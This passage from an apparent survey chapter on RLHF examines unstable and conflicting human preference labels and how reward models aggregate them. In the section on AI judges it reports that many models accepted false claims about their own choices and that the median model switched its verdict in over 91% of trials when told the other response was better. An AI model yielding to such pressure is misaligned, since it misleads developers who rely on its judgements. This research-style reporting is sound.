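Assistance games also keep many of the assumptions of ordinary inference. The standard version, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes it, assumes that the human has complete preferences and that the parameters of their bounded rationality are common knowledge. An agent could be uncertain about the planner as well as the reward, but the Armstrong-Mindermann theorem limits how much it could learn. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the human is rational with reward $R$ rather than anti-rational with reward $-R$. Any given choice is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a million choices.

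## Labels given without a settled preference

The methods in the previous section assume that annotators already have a preference that the developer can try to recover, even if the annotators make mistakes or hold false beliefs. Research on surveys and decisions suggests that for many questions people have no such preference, and produce an answer only because someone asked.

### What a label can record

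Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things that a label can record, including genuine and constructed preferences. A genuine preference exists before the question is asked. An annotator who dislikes religious language in condolence letters will reject it today and next week, however the form is worded. A constructed preference forms during the task. An annotator choosing between a warm but presumptuous letter and a plain but tactful one may go by whichever quality comes to mind first, and that may be a different quality tomorrow.

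A non-attitude is an answer with no view behind it. An annotator asked which of two near-identical acknowledgement letters is warmer may have no preference, but still has to click on one. A measurement artefact comes from the task rather than from a view of the text, as when an annotator misreads the scale or clicks on the left-hand letter every time.

In the Boltzmann model, an annotator has a fixed preference and makes occasional random errors, so the average of many answers reveals the preference. When an annotator has no settled preference, the average can reflect something else or nothing meaningful.

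| Behind the label | Same question later | Same question in other words | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference with random slips | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | The preference |
| Constructed preference | Depends on what comes to mind | Can shift in a consistent direction | A mixture that depends on the wordings and contexts used |
| Non-attitude | Close to chance | Close to chance | Nothing about the text |
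| Measurement artefact | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | The fault, if it recurs |

### Surveys and gambles

The idea of a non-attitude, an answer with no settled opinion behind it, comes from political science. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared what the same Americans told interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview hardly predicted their answers in the next. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers differed no more after four years than after two, although they should have if people had been gradually changing their minds. That fits a population in which some people hold a fixed view and the rest answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists still argue about how much of the instability comes from missing opinions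 and how much from vague questions.

Answers can also change systematically with how a question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of winning and one with a larger prize. An example would be a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, both worth $9 on average. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. Random errors would not favour one direction in this way. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, while a choice has no such starting point. Experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino later showed the same reversal.

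In a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concluded from such findings that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options, so they build an answer from whatever considerations the question brings up.

Ratings and rankings of chatbots show a milder version of the mismatch. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked all four models. The top-rated model also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, well above the 25% expected by chance. In almost a third of trials, though, a person's apparent favourite depended on whether a developer looked at the ratings or the ranking. Some of these mismatches may be near-ties. On average, both measures put the four models in the same order, so the study shows no sign of the one-way shift that Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

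### Identical text, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable labels in two public datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Every rating carries a pseudonymous ID, so other researchers can find cases where one person rated the same thing twice. For the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100.

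Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find items with similar meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure needs more caution because it is close to the 55% in an appendix that counts 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683. Participants rated up to four different responses to each opening prompt, and a pool that large probably includes pairs of these responses, which people have good reason to rate differently.

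The strictest test covered 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case by reading it.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
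| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but not yet firm | 1 | Agreement that an insurrection leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or creative content were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for their categories. But each case's category depended partly on whether the coders thought anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, so the pattern largely results from how the categories were assigned.

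The greeting's three scores could also be constructed preferences, shaped by the other responses on the screen. PRISM participants saw several responses at once, so the same "Hi there!" might have scored higher beside a broken reply than beside a livelier one. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

A deliberate retest gives cleaner evidence of instability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on their personal information. Ten of these people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgements. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the response "much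 better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

The form allowed ties, so some of the mismatches may be changes from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%. The researchers still thought the "slightly better" judgements were too unreliable for testing their reward model, and kept only the clear ones.

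People's broad wishes may be more stable than their individual labels. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and almost half of the participants edited theirs when given the chance.

### Reworded requests

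PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. On those three, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The largest gap was between two prompts about a nuclear reactor. One asked how to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to raise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator gave the first a harm rating of 100 and the second a 0. The group's average also fell, from 80 for the first wording to 65 for the second. This shift in the average looks more like a constructed preference than random error, because random errors in both directions would tend to cancel out.

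However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. A reader could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more reckless than a technical-sounding phrase. Annotators who knew nothing about reactors may also have had no view of the danger and reacted to the most alarming word.

In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a non-attitude, but concede that the annotator may have confused the two ends of the scale.

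### Removing inconsistent annotators

Unstable labels matter more if they change the verdict. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

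A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, rather than simply adding noise. In repeated simulations, they drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

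The detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure seems to add these two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

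The ratio is a doubtful measure of whether someone has a real preference. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with their danger, and does the same for every other theme. This annotator's ratio will be close to 1, which counts as no better than random. Another annotator who rates all five 90 and gives other themes lower ratings will look very consistent. Stricter annotators may therefore score well partly because they judge by topic.

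Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model with and without the suspect labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and co-workers, people chose between two photographed faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. In 87% of cases they did not notice the swap at the time, though a person with a firm preference might be expected to. Many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. This effect is known as choice blindness.

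Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs and gave written reasons for half of their choices. For four of these pairs, the page for entering reasons labelled the rejected response as the participant's choice. Participants did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none.

| Content of the written reasons | Swaps |
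|---|---|
| Reported the mismatch | 18 |
| Fitted the response the participant had chosen | 69 |
| Fitted the swapped response on the screen | 42 |
| General praise that fitted either | 71 |

One participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus when explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The response swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the participant praised that response as "specific and accurate".

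Participants had already made their choice when the swap appeared, so a real annotation system would have stored the correct label, and the 91% is not the share of labels that are wrong. Participants also saw only one response on the page, and some may have remembered their choice but not wanted to complain. The 69 sets of reasons that fitted the original choice suggest that many people remembered something of it, and nine participants who had reported nothing described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 42 sets that fitted the swapped response are better evidence for constructed preferences, because those people readily found merits in a text they had just rejected, although a person can justify either of two responses and still have a stable preference between them.

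Developers sometimes ask annotators for written reasons to check that they chose carefully. Wu's experiment counts against this common safeguard, because when annotators didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, the reasons they gave were no shorter, and took no less time to write, than reasons for choices they had actually made.

### AI judges under the same test

Developers can also use language models as judges, and Wu tested whether fifteen of them were harder to fool. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and gave its reasons. Wu then congratulated it on choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

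The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier answers were still in the text they were processing. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasons, acceptance of false accounts rose significantly in four of the fifteen, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false account.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two whose tests were spoiled by a coding error. Developers don't usually argue with an AI judge, so the finding matters most where the prompt accidentally reveals what someone wants to hear. All the judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

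### Training on swapped labels

In the last experiment, Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu used 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic as training data and reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The reward models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on unaltered test labels (smaller model) |
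|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, which a developer who monitors only accuracy would hardly notice. Wu estimates that the smaller model's gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer letter A to letter B, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins only

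$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

of the recorded comparisons. The gap falls to 1.05, less than half, but A still comes out ahead. Accuracy depends only on which letter scores higher, so with enough data it barely changes. A developer can make up for the smaller gap by rescaling the reward, so random reversals are less dangerous than the halved signal makes them sound.

Errors did more harm when they fell on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the reward model was least certain, the retrained model disagreed with the original on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of clearest pairs. People are also most likely to lack a settled preference on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, while annotators who answered at random would get about half of them right, so the experiment overstates the damage from non-attitudes.

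Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet the corrupted models' scores for their picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 numbers will normally exceed the highest of two, even if all of them are meaningless.

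### How much is ordinary noise

Careless annotation probably explains a good part of the evidence from PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording. But attention checks catch only the worst cases, and people might skim greetings precisely because they are dull. The reactor prompts are harder to attribute to carelessness, because a whole group rated one 15 points lower than the other.

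The stability of annotators' answers also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and saw some pairs again later in reverse order. Their ratings were stable across these repeats, although they agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning. Paid annotators can evidently be consistent when a task gives them something definite to judge.

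Statisticians could add parameters to the noise model to give less weight to some annotators and items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, but argue that different labels need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, reword the question behind a constructed preference, and repair the form that produced an artefact. The expanded noise models also need repeated labels from the same person, which most preference datasets lack.

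There is a good case for treating some instability as a preference in its own right. Someone who picks letter A on 75% of occasions does lean towards A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible. The difficulty is to know when this description fits. Leaving ties aside, the 68% agreement in the three-day retest is what we would see if people picked their favoured response 80% of the time on every pair, since

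$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

But we would also see this if people had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. In the first case every label carries some information, while in the second almost two thirds carry none. A third round of questions would not separate the two, because all three answers would match on 52% of pairs in both cases. With four rounds, answers should split evenly on 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second.

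Collecting more labels solves part of the problem, because random answers cancel out in a large enough sample. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly divided its human labels into random halves, estimated overall preferences from each, and found a reliability of about 0.97. Wu's training experiment also suggests that random answers cancel out. But both halves answered the same question on the same form, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they share, such as an effect of the wording. Larger samples would not have removed the gap between the two reactor prompts.

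### Collecting labels that can be checked

The cheapest precaution is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For five annotators who each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents apiece, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to make fine distinctions. An annotator who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run will usually score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats. Reversing the order of the two responses on the repeat also identifies people who favour one side of the screen.

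Repeating items in identical words can't reveal the influence of wording, so a developer can reword 10–15% of the items and give the two versions to different annotators, or to the same ones several days apart. Both versions must ask for the same thing. An annotator may rightly give different answers to "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" For condolence letters, a developer could ask some annotators which letter is warmer and others which is colder. If both groups often picked the same letter, their choices would be better evidence of the effect of how the question was asked than of the letters' warmth.

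Annotators also need a way to give no answer. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that even allowing or forbidding ties changes the data a developer collects. But a tie option is not enough, because an annotator who can't tell which of two letters is warmer has not judged them equally warm. Some annotators who do have a view may decline to answer so they can finish early, so the developer should check who uses the option and on which items. A pair that most people decline to judge is a poor source of reward, but if one person declines nearly everything, the problem is more likely to be with that person.

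None of these checks shows what annotators take a word to mean. One annotator may always read "warm" as affectionate, and another as attentive to the dead man's life. Each will repeat their own choices after a week and across different wordings. Only an interview, or a comparison of their choices on letters that separate the two readings, will show that they are answering different questions.

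## Disagreement between annotators and what a single reward does with it

Two annotators can each have firm preferences and still prefer different responses. Standard RLHF fits one score to everyone's labels, so it resolves these disagreements, usually without anyone deciding how. Whether the result is reasonable depends partly on why the annotators disagreed.

### Errors, values and readings

Suppose two annotators compare two replies to a man who has just lost his job. One reply lists the steps for claiming unemployment benefit, and the other sympathises and asks how he is coping. The annotators may disagree because one skimmed the list and missed a mistake in it. Their values may also differ, so that one thinks the man needs comfort more than advice. Or they may have read the question differently. The form asks which reply is more helpful, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful"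 can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

In the last case the question lacks measurement invariance, meaning it does not measure the same quality for every annotator. Averaging the answers mixes measurements of different things. Consistency checks miss the problem, as with the two readings of "warm", because an annotator who reads "helpful" as informative will choose the list every time.

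Psychometricians look for such questions with differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether groups differ on one question by more than their other answers predict. Sachdeva and Boudol ran a similar test on AI raters by adding a term to the Rasch model for each combination of rater and question. A positive term means the rater is harsher on that question than their general severity suggests. A developer could ask human annotators which reply is more informative, which is more supportive and which is more helpful. If two groups agree on the first two questions but split on the third, they see the replies the same way but disagree about what counts as helpful.

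Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question when annotators interpret it differently, and say that personalised models may be appropriate when annotators hold different values. These cases can be hard to separate, however, since someone may equate help with comfort because they think comfort matters more. A developer who replaces "helpful" with "supportive" will probably get more agreement, but must then decide how much weight to give support.

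### Divided pairs in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

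They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
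| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and it is easy to see why an annotator might prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

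The headline percentages alone don't establish this, because four annotators who agreed about every pair but each made independent mistakes 12% of the time would still split on 40% of pairs. The researchers also identified the causes through their own reading. A difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split, since annotators probably agree about many pairs that differ in length. Stronger evidence comes from pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, and occasional mistakes don't explain them well.

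Reward models scored two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined ratings, then measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in new pairs. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, 1.34 when they diverged strongly, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as strongly as it learns to favour a response that annotators agree is better.

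Majority voting accounts for part of this, because a vote of three to two and a vote of five to nothing produce the same label. Training on every individual label should preserve the difference, but the resulting models were no better at telling pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. AI judges also usually picked a winner whether or not annotators agreed. On MultiPref, a language model named a winner in 74% of divided pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

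### Hidden context and the Borda count

An annotator's identity, interpretation of "helpful" and tiredness can all affect a label, but the reward model receives only the request and the responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these missing influences hidden context. The instructions given to annotators can also be hidden context. In one public dataset from Anthropic, some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. If a developer pools these labels without marking the difference, the model's input doesn't include which criterion was used.

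Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what happens when a developer fits one Bradley-Terry score per option to such data. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and there are enough labels, the scores rank the options by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. With $m$ options, the Borda count of option $a$ is its average win rate against the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

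The reason lies in how the fit works. Leaving aside any penalty on large scores, the loss is lowest when each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Raising an option's score raises every term on the left. An option with a higher total of actual wins therefore needs a higher score.

Take three condolence letters. Letter A is plain, B includes a prayer and C includes a joke about the dead man. Suppose 60% of annotators rank them B, A, C, and the other 40% rank them A, C, B.

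| Letter | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B (prayer) | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C (joke) | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Letter B beats each rival head to head, but A has the highest average win rate and gets the top score. If C's score is set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B, which imply that 58% of annotators would choose A over B, when only 40% do. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, B scores 0.41 higher than A, although annotators' preferences between the two haven't changed.

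There is a case for preferring A, since no annotator ranks it last and 40% rank B last. But the preference depends on whether the dataset happens to include a letter with a joke, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a letter should include a prayer.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the affected questions, moving less than a quarter of the sampling probability was enough. The results show that reversals don't require carefully invented rankings, but the figures may not carry over to chatbots, because the options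 were survey answers such as "very likely" and their values came from an assumed model of choice.

Under Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voting theorists have long known. If the 60% who favour the prayer pretended to prefer the joke to the plain letter, A's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and B would win with 60%. Paid annotators have little reason to do this with condolence letters, but users who rate a chatbot's answers about an election might.

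### Strength of feeling

A choice records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. The users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most don't, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little time but may keep the others from affording college.

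Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of utility by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The average effect of including it is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

If everyone chooses what is better for them, 80% of the labels still favour leaving it out, and the fitted score for leaving it out is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The labels would be the same whether the low-income students gained 2 points or 2,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, no method that gives each option a single fixed score can always recover the ranking by average utility from such choices.

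Borda count ranks options in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because people differ enormously over one option and hardly at all over the rest.

Numerical ratings could in theory supply the missing information about how strong preferences are, since a model fitted to true utilities learns their average. In practice, annotators use the scale differently and can easily exaggerate. Borda count dampens extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a rule that responds fully to them could be dangerous because it would cater to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

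Choices do reveal something about how strongly people feel if people are inconsistent in the way the Boltzmann model assumes, because those who care more should make fewer mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly choices depend on them. At $\beta = 5$, someone picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time.

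Their central construction works with letters too. Suppose 20% of users value letter A at 1 and every other letter at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other letter at 0.1. Then A's win rate against any other letter is

$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50$$

All the other pairs are even as well, so you can't tell from the win rates which letter is A, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and every other letter's is 0.08. The minority's feelings are ten times as strong, but the logistic curve flattens out, so their choices can't become ten times as lopsided.

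Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average utility the method achieves. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. For large $\beta$, this lower bound is about $\beta/2$, and RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that. When training must also keep the policy close to its starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. RLHF may do much better on ordinary data than in these worst cases, but some of the loss comes from the labels themselves, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

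### What anonymous choices can reveal

When annotators split evenly between two letters, they may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one letter and half the other, or none may have a preference but the form required a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. The labels determine the average direction of preference, but not how much lasting disagreement there is or how many people had no strict preference.

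Two changes to data collection fill the gaps. An option to abstain shows how many people have no strict preference, and asking the same annotators twice reveals the lasting disagreement, $\tau$:

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two annotators give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. For an evenly split pair, $D_{\text{different}}$ is 50%. If annotators contradict themselves only 10% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. If they contradict themselves 50% of the time, $\tau$ is 0 and they are guessing.

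Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging the labels when both quantities are low, personalising when lasting disagreement is high, and asking for more information when many people abstain. Their simulations used 512 anonymous labels for each pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with an abstain option. Developers could afford that many labels only for a small sample of pairs. A high $\tau$ also doesn't show whether annotators differ in their values or in their readings, since both differences persist. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that forced choices record a decisive judgement and a deeply conflicted one identically.

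A further difficulty arises when annotators compare three letters, A, B and C. In one population, half the annotators rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two, even though everyone's middle choice is B in the first population and A in the second.

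Asking each annotator to compare all three letters resolves this example. Asking only for a favourite is enough, since only the second population ever names B. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) proved a general version in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. When many annotators each give only a few labels, comparisons of two responses can't identify the underlying mix of preferences, but rankings of three or more can, even if they are incomplete. Changing the form this way is inexpensive, but it would not fix the Pell Grant example if every user ranked the options without error, because a ranking also omits how strongly they prefer one option to another.

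Shirali and colleagues show what more a developer can learn by knowing which labels belong together. With two labels from the same person, a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct for it. With a label from every type of user on each pair, the average reward becomes recoverable, by a surprising route. Suppose there are three types, and letter A is worth 3 points more than B to the first but 1 point less to each of the others. Under the Boltzmann model with $\eta = 1$, the odds that all three choose A rather than all choose B are

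$$e^{3} \times e^{-1} \times e^{-1} = e^{1} \approx 2.7$$

The exponent is the sum of the three differences, so unanimous labels favour the letter with the higher average reward, even though two of the three types prefer the other. But all three would agree only about 9% of the time, so most pairs would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

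The result also uses consistency as a measure of how much someone cares, so a careful annotator's wishes would count more than a careless one's.

### Rewards with a spread

One response to disagreement is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each letter, in place of a single number. In the version with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

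where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with independent impressions and a different spread for each letter. A joke that some readers love and others hate should get a wide spread, and a plain letter a narrow one.

Zhang and colleagues added the correlation from Thurstone's full law and used graded labels. They measured how often a model rated a random pair that divided annotators as more divisive than a random pair from the rest, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models with a mean and a spread scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The best gain was about 0.16 on each dataset, with almost no change in how accurately the models picked the preferred response. This is a real improvement, but a model that scores 0.65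 still misjudges many pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one way to use the spread of predicted scores, working with Anthropic's pooled labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, and counted how often the models scored the harmful response higher. The cautious version of their method judged each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores.

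| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both sets of labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when judged by its average, so the benefit came from the caution. Caution suits a trade-off between usefulness and harm. It would probably make condolence letters bland, since any joke or prayer that a few readers dislike would score badly. The experiment also tested only the reward models' scores, not policies trained on them.

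In a talk on the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell described detection as the method's main use. A wide spread is a reason for a developer to look more closely at the data and perhaps record more of the hidden context, but it doesn't show who disagrees or why.

### Several rewards, or a stated context

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of weighted reward functions. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response should match the share of annotators who chose it. In the example of the three letters, a function weighted 60% that ranks them B, A, C and another weighted 40% that ranks them A, C, B would match perfectly. The developer trains a policy on each function. The system can then show the user several drafts, follow the policy that fits the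 user's stated taste, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

The method needs no information about who gave each label. Halpern and colleagues proved that a few functions can match the shares closely, but they acknowledge that the method can't recover the real groups, since many different mixtures produce the same shares. A function in the set might represent nobody's preferences because it combines one group's taste in religious language with another's taste in jokes.

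Personal reward models avoid this by learning from each user's own choices. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, found that even a few choices help. They invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would, and inferred a written profile from a sample of each user's choices. A reward model given no profile predicted 53% of the other choices. It predicted 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Simulated users follow their profiles more faithfully than people do, so the model would probably need more choices from real users.

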